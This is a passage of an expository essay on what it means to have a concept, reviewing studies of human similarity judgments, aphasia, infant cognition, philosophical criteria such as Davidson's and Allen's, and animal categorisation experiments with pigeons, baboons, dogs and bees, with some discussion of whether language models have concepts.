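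The model gives each object a score, zero or higher, on a set of dimensions, and adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. Suppose there are three dimensions, for food, redness and vehicles, and a strawberry scores (2, 1, 0), a banana (2, 0, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1, 2). The strawberry and the banana have a similarity of 4, the strawberry and the fire engine 1, and the banana and the fire engine 0. The model turns these into probabilities by comparing exponentials:

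P(fire engine is the odd one out) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.94

The researchers started with 90 dimensions and trained the model to keep most scores near zero, which left 49. Other people readily agreed on labels for most of these, such as "food-related" or "red". For any single object, between six and eleven dimensions were enough to achieve 95 to 99 percent of the model's performance. New participants then made 43,200 choices among 48 of the objects, and the model predicted the resulting similarities almost as well as was possible given how much people disagreed.

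Riesenhuber takes the results to show that people share a mental representation of objects. This seems to conflict with the many different concepts of a finch that Marti and colleagues found, but the two studies treated disagreement differently. Hebart and his colleagues pooled everyone's choices and counted differences between people as noise that no model could predict, while Marti and colleagues reported such differences as their finding. Participants in the odd-one-out study made roughly 300 choices each on average, too few to describe any one person's view of 1,854 objects, so the data describe what a large group has in common. Participants may still have named the pictures silently before choosing.

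Drawings are another way to study concepts without relying on verbal answers. In *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches that players of an online game made between 2016 and 2019 in 236 countries and territories. The game gives players a word such as "pizza" and 20 seconds to draw it while a neural network tries to guess the word. The researchers used another network to turn each sketch into a vector, limited how many sketches each country could contribute per word, and looked for clusters among the 223 million that remained.

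People drew most of the 344 words in a few common ways, with a median of two clusters of drawings per word. Doughnut had one cluster, pizza had two (a slice and a whole pie), watermelon had nine and crow had the most, with 21. The sketch most similar to a pizza slice was usually a triangle, and the whole pizza ranked 284th of the 344 categories. Across all the words, lists of the most similar concepts based on sketches barely correlated with lists based on how words occur in text (0.098 on average). Pera and colleagues also found that countries with similar drawings tended to give similar answers in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and values. This match was 32 percent closer than one based on the countries' languages.

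Counting clusters is a poor way to count concepts, though. Fish drawings formed two clusters because some people drew the fish facing left and others facing right, a difference unrelated to what people think a fish is. Someone who draws a slice of pizza still knows that pizzas come whole. The drawings are useful evidence of which image comes to mind first, or which is easiest to draw in a few seconds.

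Other limits come from the game. The data contain only sketches that the game's network recognised, so the most unusual drawings are missing, and the game could stop players before they had finished. Americans made 41.3 percent of the original sketches. The comparison with language was also rather unequal because it gave every country the scores of its main language, so Australia and the United States had identical language scores even though their drawings could differ. Each drawing was also prompted by a word, so the task shows how people respond to a word when they have to draw their answer.

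### People without usable speech

Stronger evidence that concepts can work without words comes from people who have lost language or have not yet learned it. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can barely speak or follow a sentence. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who had great difficulty with sentences in which swapping two nouns changes who did what to whom. They could still do subtractions and sums with brackets, where order and structure matter just as much.

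Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, cite contrary evidence. Some people with aphasia do badly on reasoning tests that appear to need no language. They can also have trouble attending to a single property, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. Yet their ability to work out what other people are thinking is largely intact.

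When people with aphasia are tested on reasoning, their successes are stronger evidence about the role of language than their failures. Strokes often damage brain tissue outside the language areas, so a person with aphasia may reason poorly for reasons unrelated to language. It is harder to find another explanation when a person with almost no usable language reasons well, unless the tests miss some surviving inner speech. Such cases show that an adult can use some concepts without much language. But these people had language for most of their lives, so they may have needed it to acquire those concepts.

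Infants have hardly begun to learn language and can't follow instructions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. Babies tend to look longer at new or unexpected events. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll on a small stage and raised a screen in front of it. A hand then visibly put a second doll behind the screen, and the screen dropped to reveal either two dolls or one. The babies looked longer at one doll. When the scene began with two dolls and the hand took one away, they looked longer at two. Wynn concluded that infants can do simple addition and subtraction, which would mean they have some concept of number before they have words for it.

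In 2002, Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks proposed a simpler explanation, that babies prefer to look at a familiar display. In both scenes, the wrong answer is also the number of dolls the baby saw at the start, so a baby with this preference will look longer at one doll in the first case and at two in the second, without adding or subtracting. To account for further results, they combined this preference with a general tendency to look longer when there is more to see. Other psychologists suggested that babies keep track of each doll and notice when one is missing or extra, which requires memory for objects but no concept of TWO.

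Attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Ann Wakeley and her colleagues failed to find the effect in 2000, while others found it. A 2017 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 12 studies with 550 infants in total, found that infants did look longer at the wrong answers, by about a third of a standard deviation. It also found signs that failed attempts were less likely to be published, though this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The looking pattern is therefore probably real but small. Repeating the same experiment cannot settle what causes the pattern, because it would recur whether infants were doing arithmetic or simply preferred familiar displays.

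### Whether language helps to form concepts

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is primarily a tool for communication and that thought does not depend on it. They draw partly on aphasia and partly on brain scans, which show a network of areas that becomes active when people hear or read sentences. As Lupyan and colleagues describe the findings, this network does not become active when people work with numbers, interpret actions or consider what someone else believes. Fedorenko and her co-authors add that languages have features that suit communication, such as short forms for common words.

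Lupyan and colleagues accept the scans but dispute the conclusion drawn from them. Heavily practised skills, including grammar and the sounds of speech, may come to occupy specialised parts of the brain, but this doesn't mean that other abilities developed without the help of language. Someone who learned a map on paper can still use it from memory long after putting the paper away. The scans show which areas are active during a task, whereas Lupyan and colleagues' claim is about how people became able to do it.

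They support that claim with studies of people whose access to language differs. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with some tasks about space and about other people's beliefs. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live in a society that counts. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of language, because children without a shared language also miss conversation and much of ordinary schooling. In laboratory experiments that hold the rest of their experience constant, adults learn new categories more easily if the categories have names or easily named parts. Tasks that interfere with language make it harder for people to learn rules and to attend to one property at a time.

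Lupyan and colleagues explain these effects by treating a vocabulary as a stock of ready-made groupings. Very few people could invent a system of number words, but almost any child can learn one. Earlier speakers have already found the groupings, and the child learns from the words which ones are worth making. On this view, an infant or an animal could form many concepts unaided but would be unlikely to form the concept SEVENTEEN.

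The two positions are partly compatible. Language could be unnecessary for using a concept but very helpful, or in some cases essential, for acquiring it. The aphasia evidence supports the first claim, and the learning experiments support the second. The two sides still disagree about how many human concepts depend on language in this way, and neither has counted them.

Lupyan and colleagues also take the wide range of abilities in language models as a sign that text contains much of the structure of human concepts. They say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data. They predict that networks trained without language could match the intelligence of non-human animals but would struggle with analogies and with other people's beliefs. Pera and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their sketches that models trained on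 words alone will miss much of how people picture things. Both groups could be right, since a vocabulary can convey the grouping PIZZA without conveying whether a person thinks first of a slice or a whole pie.

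## Deciding what would count as having a concept

Whether a network trained only on text could have the concept PIZZA depends partly on what the network can do and partly on what having a concept involves. If a researcher doesn't decide what having a concept involves until after the test, the same result can support opposite conclusions. In 1976, Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues trained pigeons to peck at photographs that contained trees, and the birds then sorted photographs they had never seen. If having the concept TREE means telling trees from other things, the pigeons had it, but if it means knowing that trees are alive, the experiment had no bearing on the question. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, note that Herrnstein's paper has the word "concepts" in its title but never defines it, and otherwise refers almost entirely to categories. Other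 writers still cited the paper widely as proof that pigeons have concepts.

Allen and Hauser's example is the distributor, the part of an older car engine that sends current to the spark plugs. Anyone can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of engine parts by shape, without knowing what they do. Someone who knows their purpose might get the same score, but could also recognise a distributor with an unfamiliar shape and reject a dummy. A researcher who cares about this difference has to say so before the test and add the unfamiliar distributor and the dummy to the pile. Otherwise, people can raise or lower the standard after seeing the results to suit the conclusion they favour.

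### Davidson's argument that thought requires language

The philosopher Donald Davidson set the bar very high. He accepted that a dog can tell cats from other things and learn from its mistakes, but denied that this gives the dog the concept of a cat. For that, the dog would need some beliefs about cats, for example that they are alive and can climb, and those beliefs would involve further concepts. Davidson also held that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument as follows:

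1. A creature with any propositional attitudes (states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case) has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.
4. Therefore, a creature with any propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson supported the second premise by pointing out that a belief can be true or false, and he thought that nobody could have a belief without understanding this. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, reaches in and is surprised to find nothing. Their surprise shows that they can distinguish what they believed from what was there. Davidson supported the third premise by proposing that people come to think of the world as independent of their beliefs by talking to each other about the same objects, a process he called triangulation.

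Roskies replies that the argument fails on every consistent reading of "the concept of belief". On a demanding reading, having the concept means understanding that another person can believe something false, which children show in standard tests at about age four. But two- and three-year-olds already tell people what they think and want, so they have beliefs before they have this concept, and the second premise is false. Some psychologists argue from non-verbal tests that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are right, the third premise is false instead.

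On a weaker reading, having the concept of belief only means understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. Davidson treated surprise as the sign of this understanding. Roskies answers that infants show surprise before they have language, and cites Karen Wynn's doll experiments, although a preference for familiar displays could explain those results. Even if the infants were surprised, they might have been reacting to a failed expectation without realising that they had been wrong.

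Davidson could therefore insist that real surprise requires more than infants have shown, but he would still need a reason to think it requires language. Triangulation does not provide that reason. Roskies points out that two creatures could attend to the same object through joint action, without speech. She adds that a creature must already see its partner as part of an outside world before the partner can help it form the idea of such a world.

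Davidson also used the example of a dog that has chased a cat up a maple tree. Nothing seems to settle whether the dog thinks the cat went up the tree or up the maple, so Davidson doubted that the dog had any definite thought. Roskies observes that thoughts and sentences could both have definite content without thoughts requiring sentences, since other things might have definite content too. The example shows how hard it is to put an animal's thought into words, which is a separate problem from whether the animal has a definite thought.

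Davidson's case for requiring language is therefore weak, but he had good reason to say that discrimination is not enough and that a thinker must be capable of error. His criterion would not automatically favour language models either. He used "language" to mean the ability to express one's thoughts and to understand other people's. In 1990, he argued that a machine that only exchanged text could not use words meaningfully, because it had too little direct contact with the things people talk about.

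### Whether "animal concept" has a testable meaning

In 1994, the psychologists Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes raised a different objection. They did not claim that concepts are too sophisticated for animals, but that nobody had explained what a concept without language would be. Aguilera (2011), in *Conceptos Animales*, describes how they went through three accounts of human concepts in turn. The argument can be set out like this:

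1. To test whether an animal has a concept, researchers need an account of concepts that applies to creatures without language.
2. The definition account links the words of a language to the elements of human thought, so it does not apply.
3. The exemplar account, applied to animals, becomes an account of stimulus generalisation, which means responding to a new thing as one did to similar things before.
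4. The prototype account could apply to animals, but no experiment could distinguish an animal's prototype from stimulus generalisation.
5. Therefore, the claim that an animal has a concept either has no clear meaning or cannot be tested.

The third premise depends on what links the remembered examples. For a pigeon, the only link between the photographs it remembers may be that pecking at them brought food. A person remembers several dogs as dogs, but can also think of any one of them as a mammal or a pet, and can infer that it has lungs because it is a mammal. Stimulus generalisation doesn't explain how one item can belong to several groupings or how a grouping can support an inference. Chater and Heyes added that researchers who study human concepts take their list of concepts from the words of a language, whereas those who study animals have to find out what the concepts are.

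Aguilera replies that the three accounts describe how concepts store information, not what a creature must be able to do to count as having one. Someone could know everything about how a pigeon stores photographs and still have to decide whether what it stores amounts to a concept. She also finds it unclear what the argument rests on. If it rests on the theories available in 1994, it shows at most that psychologists lacked a suitable theory. If Chater and Heyes meant that concepts and language are inseparable in principle, they needed more than a survey of existing theories to show it.

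Aguilera instead adopts Daniel Weiskopf's view that "concept" names a role in thinking, which prototypes, exemplars and theories can all play. A researcher can then ask whether anything in an animal plays that role before asking how it is structured. This answers the charge that animal concepts make no sense, but leaves open which behaviour would reveal the role. Chater and Heyes's comparison with people suggests two candidates: treating the same item as a member of different groups, and drawing conclusions from its membership. The second is the better test, because an animal could sort the same pictures in two ways by learning two separate habits.

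### Noticing and correcting mistakes

Allen and Hauser distinguish between recognising an X and recognising something *as* an X. Harvester ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, identifying them by chemicals that form during decay. If an experimenter daubs a live ant with one of these chemicals, oleic acid, the others carry it away too. Normally only dead ants smell like this, so the ants are good at recognising dead ants, but nothing suggests that they recognise them *as* dead. People use many signs of death and can revise them. For example, once doctors knew how to resuscitate patients, they still treated a missing pulse as evidence of death but no longer as proof.

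Colin Allen developed this idea into a general approach in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* reports it, we can reasonably attribute a concept of X to an organism that meets three conditions:

- It systematically tells some Xs from some other things.
- It can detect some of the mistakes it makes in doing so.
- It can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those mistakes.

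Suppose a walker mistakes a phone mast disguised as a pine for a real tree, then notices the bolts and afterwards looks at trunks more carefully. To notice the mistake, the walker must compare what they see with a lasting idea of what a tree is. Allen argued that an animal that catches its own errors must likewise have an internal standard independent of what it perceives at that moment, and that we can reasonably call that standard a concept.

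Allen did not intend his conditions as a definition. He compared them to blood on a pair of socks, which can be a good reason to suspect the owner of murder but is neither necessary for guilt nor proof of it. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, objects that Allen's argument is more ambitious than this comparison implies, because if only a concept can explain error detection, then error detection is enough to establish a concept. Parellada also considers the conditions a proposal about what to call a concept, although Allen presented them as an empirical approach. Parellada seems right about this, since an experiment can show whether an animal meets the conditions but not whether they are the right ones. The conditions are still useful as long as researchers adopt them openly and in advance.

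The second condition, that the animal can detect its own mistakes, is the hardest to test. A pigeon that pecks at the wrong photograph and gets no food may do better next time, but it learned of the mistake from the missing food. To meet the condition, it would have to react to the mistake before learning the outcome, perhaps by breaking off, looking again and changing its choice. Even then, it might have changed its choice only because it got a better view. The evidence would be stronger if it later sorted other photographs more accurately without further rewards.

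Language models raise the opposite difficulty, because they often correct themselves in writing. A chatbot might call a whale a fish and take it back in the next sentence. But its training text contains many corrections by people, so it could be imitating them without checking its answer against anything. Its weights also normally stay the same while people use it, so anything it learns from a mistake may be lost when the conversation ends.

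### Combining ideas in new ways

Another criterion concerns what a thinker can do with concepts once it has them. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in 1982:

If someone can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G*, they can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*.

Someone who can think that the oak is tall and that the maple is diseased can also think that the oak is diseased and the maple is tall. Ten concepts of trees and ten of properties can be combined into 100 such thoughts. A creature that responds to a tall oak as a single pattern may have no separate representation of oaks or height to use in other combinations.

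The constraint does not require language, because it concerns which thoughts are possible rather than what form they take. Elisabeth Camp has suggested that some animals think with something like maps. The parts of a map can be combined in many ways, so the same lion symbol can appear by the river or by the rocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts that mental maps seem unable to express some thoughts, such as that there is a lion somewhere or that all lions are dangerous. An animal with a mental map could therefore recombine many ideas but not think everything that a sentence can express.

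Camp also points out an easy way to meet the constraint. An animal that can see a green fruit and a blue bug would probably register a blue fruit if it saw one. It might still be unable to think of a blue fruit when none was there, or to work out what to do about one. Camp's more demanding version requires a thinker to form new combinations fairly independently of the present stimulus. A pigeon that pecks at a photograph in front of it provides no evidence of this ability. Birds that return for hidden food are better candidates, since they act on things they can't see.

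A language model can easily combine words in new ways, but a grammatical sentence about a blue banana does not show that the model has combined the ideas. A better test would ask for something that follows from the combination. It is less clear what would count as independence from the stimulus, because a chatbot usually writes in response to a prompt. A test could check whether it uses a relevant idea that the prompt doesn't mention. If someone asks for a party menu for a guest with a nut allergy, a chatbot that leaves out marzipan may have made a connection that was not in the request. It might instead have copied the advice from a similar menu, so the test would need an unusual case.

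### Functions and the possibility of error

A thinker with the concept TREE can mistakenly apply it to something that is not a tree. If this were impossible, the concept would stand for whatever triggered it. The requirement that a representation can be misapplied is weaker than Allen's, because a creature can be wrong without ever noticing. It is also harder to check than it looks, because whether a behaviour is a mistake depends on what the creature's internal state represents. When ants carry off a live nestmate covered in oleic acid, they are making a mistake if their internal state represents death, but not if it represents the acid.

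Many philosophers use a system's function to decide between such descriptions. Ants probably evolved the response because removing corpses protects the nest from disease, which is a reason to say that their internal state is about corpses and that they mistook the live nestmate for one. The state would then be a representation, but not necessarily a concept, since the ants may be unable to use it for anything else.

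The philosopher Patrick Butlin applies the same approach to machines. He argues as follows about GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that its developers had trained only to predict text:

1. Part of a system represents something only if its function is to carry information about that thing.
2. The functions of the parts depend on the function of the whole system, which comes from what its makers designed or trained it to do.
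3. The function of GPT-3 is to continue text.
4. Therefore, its parts represent words such as "skin" and "rash", but not skin or rashes.

GPT-3 could answer many trivia questions, but Butlin thinks this was because true sentences are often common. If most people wrote that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a system whose only function was to predict text would do its job well by writing the same, even though it is false. Butlin contrasts this with a chatbot for medical advice, which would need an accurate record of the user's symptoms to do its job. Parts of the chatbot would therefore have the function of representing those symptoms, even if all its information came from text.

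According to Butlin, a chatbot could have the concept of a headache without ever having had one. People can talk about diseases they barely understand because their words get their meaning partly from how the rest of the community uses them, and a chatbot that uses the same words could share the concepts this way. Like Evans, Butlin also requires that the chatbot be able to recombine its representations.

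The argument about GPT-3 is weakest where it moves from the system's task to the functions of its parts. Someone solving a crossword only has to fill in words, but knowing about rivers helps. Similarly, keeping track of facts about rashes might help a model predict medical text, and if it does, some of the model's parts could have the function of tracking those facts. Ruling this out because the overall task is prediction would come close to the redescription fallacy. The argument also applies less well to current chatbots. Butlin counts the purposes for which people modify a system as well as those for which they make it, so post-training can give a chatbot functions beyond prediction.

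If functions come from a system's history, two models with identical weights could represent different things because their developers trained them for different purposes. No test of their answers or activations would reveal the difference. Researchers who adopt this criterion therefore need to know how a model was made as well as what it does.

### Recombination as a hypothesis

Nicholas Shea is more cautious about making any one feature a requirement. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, he starts with the representations people use in deliberate thinking and asks what they are like. He expects them to recombine freely, but allows that this could be false. Flexible thinking might instead depend on clever inferences between representations that each combine only with others of a particular kind. Shea says we would then have been wrong about a property of concepts. If free recombination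 were part of the definition, the same discovery would mean that people had no concepts.

Shea accepts that researchers can define "concept" in several ways. One definition might require only a general-purpose ability to combine representations, and could include young children, computer systems and perhaps some animals. A more demanding one might also require working memory, control over attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A language model could meet the first definition but not the second. He recommends stating which abilities a definition includes and what they explain, because a system that can only combine representations would lack the powers of inference that the other abilities give people.

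The table applies the main criteria to a thermostat, a pigeon that has learned to sort photographs of trees, and a current language model. "Not shown" means that the sorting result does not settle whether the pigeon meets the criterion.

| Criterion | What would show it | What would not | Thermostat | Pigeon | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic discrimination | Correct sorting of new items | Success on familiar items only | Yes, for temperature | Yes | Yes, in text |
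| Possible misapplication | A function that makes some responses wrong | A response that an observer dislikes | Yes, as when a nearby lamp warms it | Unclear: the response may be about trees or about pictures that bring food | Depends partly on its training |
| Detecting errors and improving | Self-correction without feedback, then better sorting | Improvement after rewards | No | Not shown | Often corrects itself in text, but may be imitating people |
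| Inference from a grouping | A new conclusion about an item because of its group | A fixed response to the group | No | Not shown | Gives such answers, but may have copied them |
| Generality constraint | Suitable use of new combinations | A grammatical sentence | No | Not shown | Easily combines words; ideas need further tests |
| Stimulus independence | Use of a combination that nothing present suggests | A response to a picture in view | No | Not shown | Possible, if it uses relevant ideas missing from the prompt |
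| Concept of belief | Recognising that one's own belief was false | A startled reaction or the words "I was wrong" | No | Not shown | Can discuss false beliefs, which is not enough |

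## Testing animals by training and transfer

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to understand numbers. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him to do sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. He answered strangers too, and a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans usually gave the right answer if the questioner knew it and stood where he could see them, but failed if the questioner didn't know it or was out of sight. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, without realising it. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw this movement.

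Thousands more correct answers under the original conditions would not have exposed the mistake, because the questioner's posture and the correct number always went together. Pfungst had to separate them. Researchers now try to keep themselves out of the animal's sight, or let a machine present the items, and they treat other possible cues in the same way. A typical experiment on animal concepts has four steps:

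1. Choose a category and collect many examples of things that belong to it and things that don't.
2. Use rewards to train the animal to respond differently to the two groups.
3. Test it on new items, and reward either every response or none, so that the food gives no clue to the right answer.
4. Change one cue at a time to find out which ones the animal relies on.

The third step is the transfer test, which shows whether what the animal learned extends beyond the training items. If the experimenter gave food only for correct responses, an animal that saw each new item several times could learn the answers during the test. Its first response to each item would still test transfer, but its overall score would mix transfer with new learning.

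### Pigeons that sort photographs

Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published the classic experiment of this kind in 1964. They trained pigeons to distinguish colour slides that showed people from similar slides that did not. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, in *Concept Learning in Animals*, report that the birds also sorted slides they had never seen. Pigeons in later experiments learned to pick out underwater photographs of fish, which they could not have known from everyday life. Most researchers had avoided such varied material because, according to Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), it was hard and expensive to study learning with the open-ended range of examples found in nature.

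The psychologist David Premack suggested in 1976 that other animals might learn to tell one class from everything else, but that only primates divide the world into many classes. Edward Wasserman and his colleagues responded with a task modelled on a parent who points to a picture and asks a child to name it. A pigeon saw a photograph of a cat, a flower, a car or a chair and pecked one of four keys to indicate which it was. The birds trained on ten photographs from each category until they reached 80 percent accuracy, and the researchers then added ten new photographs per category. The birds scored 81 percent on the old photographs and 64 percent on the new ones, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They learned to sort cars and chairs as well as they sorted cats and flowers.

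### Memory and accidental cues

The lower score on new photographs suggests that the pigeons had memorised some of the old ones. Pigeons are very good at memorising pictures. In 1984, William Vaughan and Sharon Greene assigned 320 pictures at random to two groups of 160, one of which earned food, and pigeons learned to tell the groups apart. No common feature distinguished one group from the other, so the birds must have remembered the pictures individually.

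Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005), in *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons*, looked for the limit of this ability. Over 700 sessions, they gave two pigeons a growing set of pictures, each of which they had randomly assigned to a left or a right response. One bird finished with 73 percent accuracy on more than 1,800 pictures. If it remembered a share k of them and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be

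k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.73

which makes k 0.46, or about 830 pictures. A pigeon could therefore pass a test with a few hundred photographs of trees without noticing that they all contain trees, as long as the test reuses the training photographs.

But memory for individual pictures does not explain success with new ones. Wasserman's group trained pigeons on 2,000 photographs, showing each photograph only once. In the last ten days of training, the birds chose the correct key out of four 70 percent of the time. In another experiment, sessions with the same 40 photographs alternated with sessions in which every photograph was new. The birds reached 85 percent on the repeated photographs and 66 percent on the new ones, so most of what they had learned did not depend on having seen a particular photograph before.

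A pigeon that remembers individual photographs could still do well on new ones by responding to each as it did to the most similar one it remembers. If so, birds trained with more examples should do better on new photographs, because they are more likely to remember a similar one. Pigeons in another experiment showed this pattern. Those trained with one example per category learned in 6 days but scored only 27 percent on new photographs, barely better than guessing. Those trained with four examples took 11 days and scored 45 percent, and those trained with twelve took 22 days and scored 62 percent. Birds that learned a summary of each category might show the same improvement, so these scores do not reveal how the birds stored the information.

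An animal may also sort new items correctly by using a cue that has little to do with the category. D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, trained seven capuchin monkeys to tell slides with people from slides without them. After seeing 20 to 100 examples, all seven sorted new slides better than chance on first viewing. But the monkeys' mistakes suggested a simpler explanation. They tended to treat a slide as containing a person if it had a patch of red or pinkish colour, such as the flesh of a watermelon. Skin often produces such a patch, so a monkey could sort most of the slides correctly by looking only for the colour.

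The online book *Avian Visual Cognition* describes the same problem in birds, which often sort pictures by details unrelated to the experimenter's intended category. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) complained that many experiments reveal little about which cues the animals use. Without that information, it's hard to compare an animal's categories with a person's. To test the colour explanation, a researcher could show the monkeys black-and-white pictures of people, or add red patches to pictures of empty streets. A monkey that relied on red patches would pass over the black-and-white pictures and choose the altered street scenes.

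Even if a researcher excludes every such cue, the animal may be relying on overall resemblance. In an experiment by Suzette Astley and Wasserman, each pigeon earned food for pecking at 12 photographs from one category, such as people. Pecking at 48 other photographs, 12 of them from the same category, earned nothing. A pigeon could not solve this task by recognising the category, but 43 percent of the birds' mistaken pecks went to the unrewarded photographs from that category, compared with the 25 percent expected if the mistakes had been spread evenly. The pigeons evidently found photographs in the same category similar, even though they were not rewarded for grouping them.

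Zentall and colleagues conclude that people and animals form everyday categories in much the same way, by extending a response to similar-looking things. This is plausible for recognising a chair at a glance, but people can also overrule resemblance, as when they insist that a dog altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Photograph sorting cannot show whether a pigeon could do anything similar. To test this, researchers need tasks in which things that belong together do not look alike.

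### Groups whose members look different

One way to create such a group is to give unrelated things the same consequence. In a 1989 experiment, Peter Urcuioli and his colleagues trained pigeons to choose one shape after seeing either a red light or vertical lines, and another shape after a green light or horizontal lines. The birds then learned new choices for the coloured lights alone, for example blue after red and white after green. Finally, the researchers tested them on the lines with these new choices. Most of the birds applied what they had learned about red to the vertical lines, choosing blue after them without having been trained to do so.

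This is close to drawing a conclusion about an item because of its group, which sorting photographs does not require. But a chain of associations might explain the result. If both red and vertical lines make the pigeon expect a circle, then learning to choose blue after red also links the expected circle to blue. Vertical lines then lead the pigeon to expect the circle and so to choose blue. Urcuioli himself proposed an explanation of this type. The experiment therefore shows that new information can spread through a group, but the group may be only a set of things associated with the same thing.

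Other studies test whether animals can group objects by use. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues taught three chimpanzees to apply one symbol to three foods (an orange, bread and bean-cake) and another to three tools (a stick, a key and money). Two of the three chimpanzees then correctly labelled new foods and tools. They may have relied partly on appearance, since foods often look more like each other than like tools.

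A 2025 study by Claudia Fugazza and her colleagues reduced this problem by using toys that did not look alike within each group. The subjects were pet dogs with an unusual talent for learning toy names. The owners taught them one word for toys they used in tugging games and another for toys they threw. The owners then introduced new toys and played with each in one of the two ways, without saying either word. When the owners later used one of the words to ask for a toy, the dogs tended to choose a new toy from the matching game.

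The dogs had extended a word based on what they had done with a toy, which is similar to recognising an unfamiliar engine distributor by its purpose. But they may not have had an idea of a toy's function, because the word could have reminded them of tugging, and tugging could have reminded them of the toys they had tugged. A stricter test would use a toy that the dogs had never played with but could see was suitable for only one of the games.

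### Same and different

Things that don't look alike can also be grouped by a relation. A pair of identical cups doesn't look like a pair of identical shoes, but in each pair the two objects are the same. An animal that has learned to give one response to identical objects and another to different ones should be able to do so with objects it has never seen. Memorizing the right response to each training display would not be enough for this.

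Wasserman and his colleagues showed pigeons displays of 16 small computer icons and trained them to peck one button if all the icons were identical and another if they were all different. The pigeons reached 83 to 93 percent accuracy on the training displays and 71 to 79 percent on displays of new icons. But when the researchers reduced the display to two different icons, the pigeons kept pecking the "same" button and eventually stopped responding. This failure complicates what otherwise looks like good evidence for a concept of sameness.

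The explanation they arrived at uses entropy, a measure of variety from information theory. If a share pᵢ of the icons on a display are of type i, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … )

When all 16 icons are identical, p₁ is 1 and the entropy is 0. When all 16 are different, each share is 1/16 and the entropy is 4 bits, because identifying one of 16 equally common types takes four yes-or-no questions. A display of two different icons has an entropy of 1 bit, because one question is enough. A pigeon that has learned to press one button for an entropy of 0 and another for 4 will treat that display as "same", because 1 is closer to 0 than to 4.

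To measure this effect, the researchers trained pigeons on 16 icons and then tested them on smaller displays, with food after every response. As the number of icons fell, the displays of different icons became less varied, while those of identical icons stayed at 0:

| Icons on the display | Entropy if all different | Pigeons' accuracy on same and different displays together |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 bits | 89% |
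| 14 | 3.8 bits | 83% |
| 12 | 3.6 bits | 79% |
| 8 | 3.0 bits | 73% |
| 4 | 2.0 bits | 54% |
| 2 | 1.0 bit | 49% |

The pigeons were answering consistently, even though their score of 49 percent was about what guessing would produce. Their responses to identical icons hardly changed with the number of icons, so almost all the extra mistakes came from displays of different ones. If they were right about 90 percent of the identical pairs, for example, they must have called only about 8 percent of the different pairs "different". Their responses to mixed displays of 16 icons were also graded, with "different" a more likely choice for eight types of icon with two copies each (3 bits) than for two types with eight copies each (1 bit).

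Baboons responded similarly. In *Same-Different Conceptualization by Baboons (Papio papio)*, Wasserman, Fagot and Young trained six baboons on the same kind of display, and entropy predicted their responses to mixed displays better than several other measures. Experiments with blurred icons and irregular positions suggested that the baboons were not simply judging how orderly the display looked. Their accuracy was 91 percent on training displays and 81 percent on new icons, but it also dropped when displays had fewer icons.

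When college students were given the task, the instructions never mentioned sameness or difference, so the students had to work out what the two keys were for. Most of them treated any display with at least two kinds of icon as different, even if it contained only two icons. A minority responded to the amount of variety, much as the pigeons had. People therefore seem able to use variety too, but most of them apply a sharp distinction that the pigeons and baboons did not show. The pigeons in these experiments learned something closer to VARIED than to DIFFERENT.

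### Ducklings and honeybees

Experiments with only two or three objects avoid the large difference in variety between 16 identical icons and 16 different ones. In 2016, Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik tested newly hatched ducklings, which learn to follow the first moving thing they see. They showed each duckling a moving pair of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. The duckling then chose between two new pairs, one matching and one not. About two thirds preferred the pair with the relation they had first seen, without food rewards or lengthy training. The two kinds of pair still differ by 1 bit of entropy, so the ducklings might have learned how varied the first pair was, rather than whether its objects matched.

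In 2001, Martin Giurfa and his colleagues trained honeybees to fly past a coloured disc into a Y-shaped maze, where the arm marked with the same colour held sugar water. Bees that had learned to match colours could then match black-and-white striped patterns they had never seen, even though the tests gave no reward. Other bees learned to choose the arm that did not match, and bees trained with scents could transfer the rule to colours.

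However, a bee could match by recognising that it had just seen something, without representing the relation between the two patterns. In 2018, Alex Cope and his colleagues simulated part of a bee's brain and found that a simple network could solve the task if it responded more weakly to a repeated stimulus than to a new one. The bee would only need to fly towards whatever produced the weaker response. This explanation works well for matching a single item, but not if both choices are equally new.

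### Matching one relation to another

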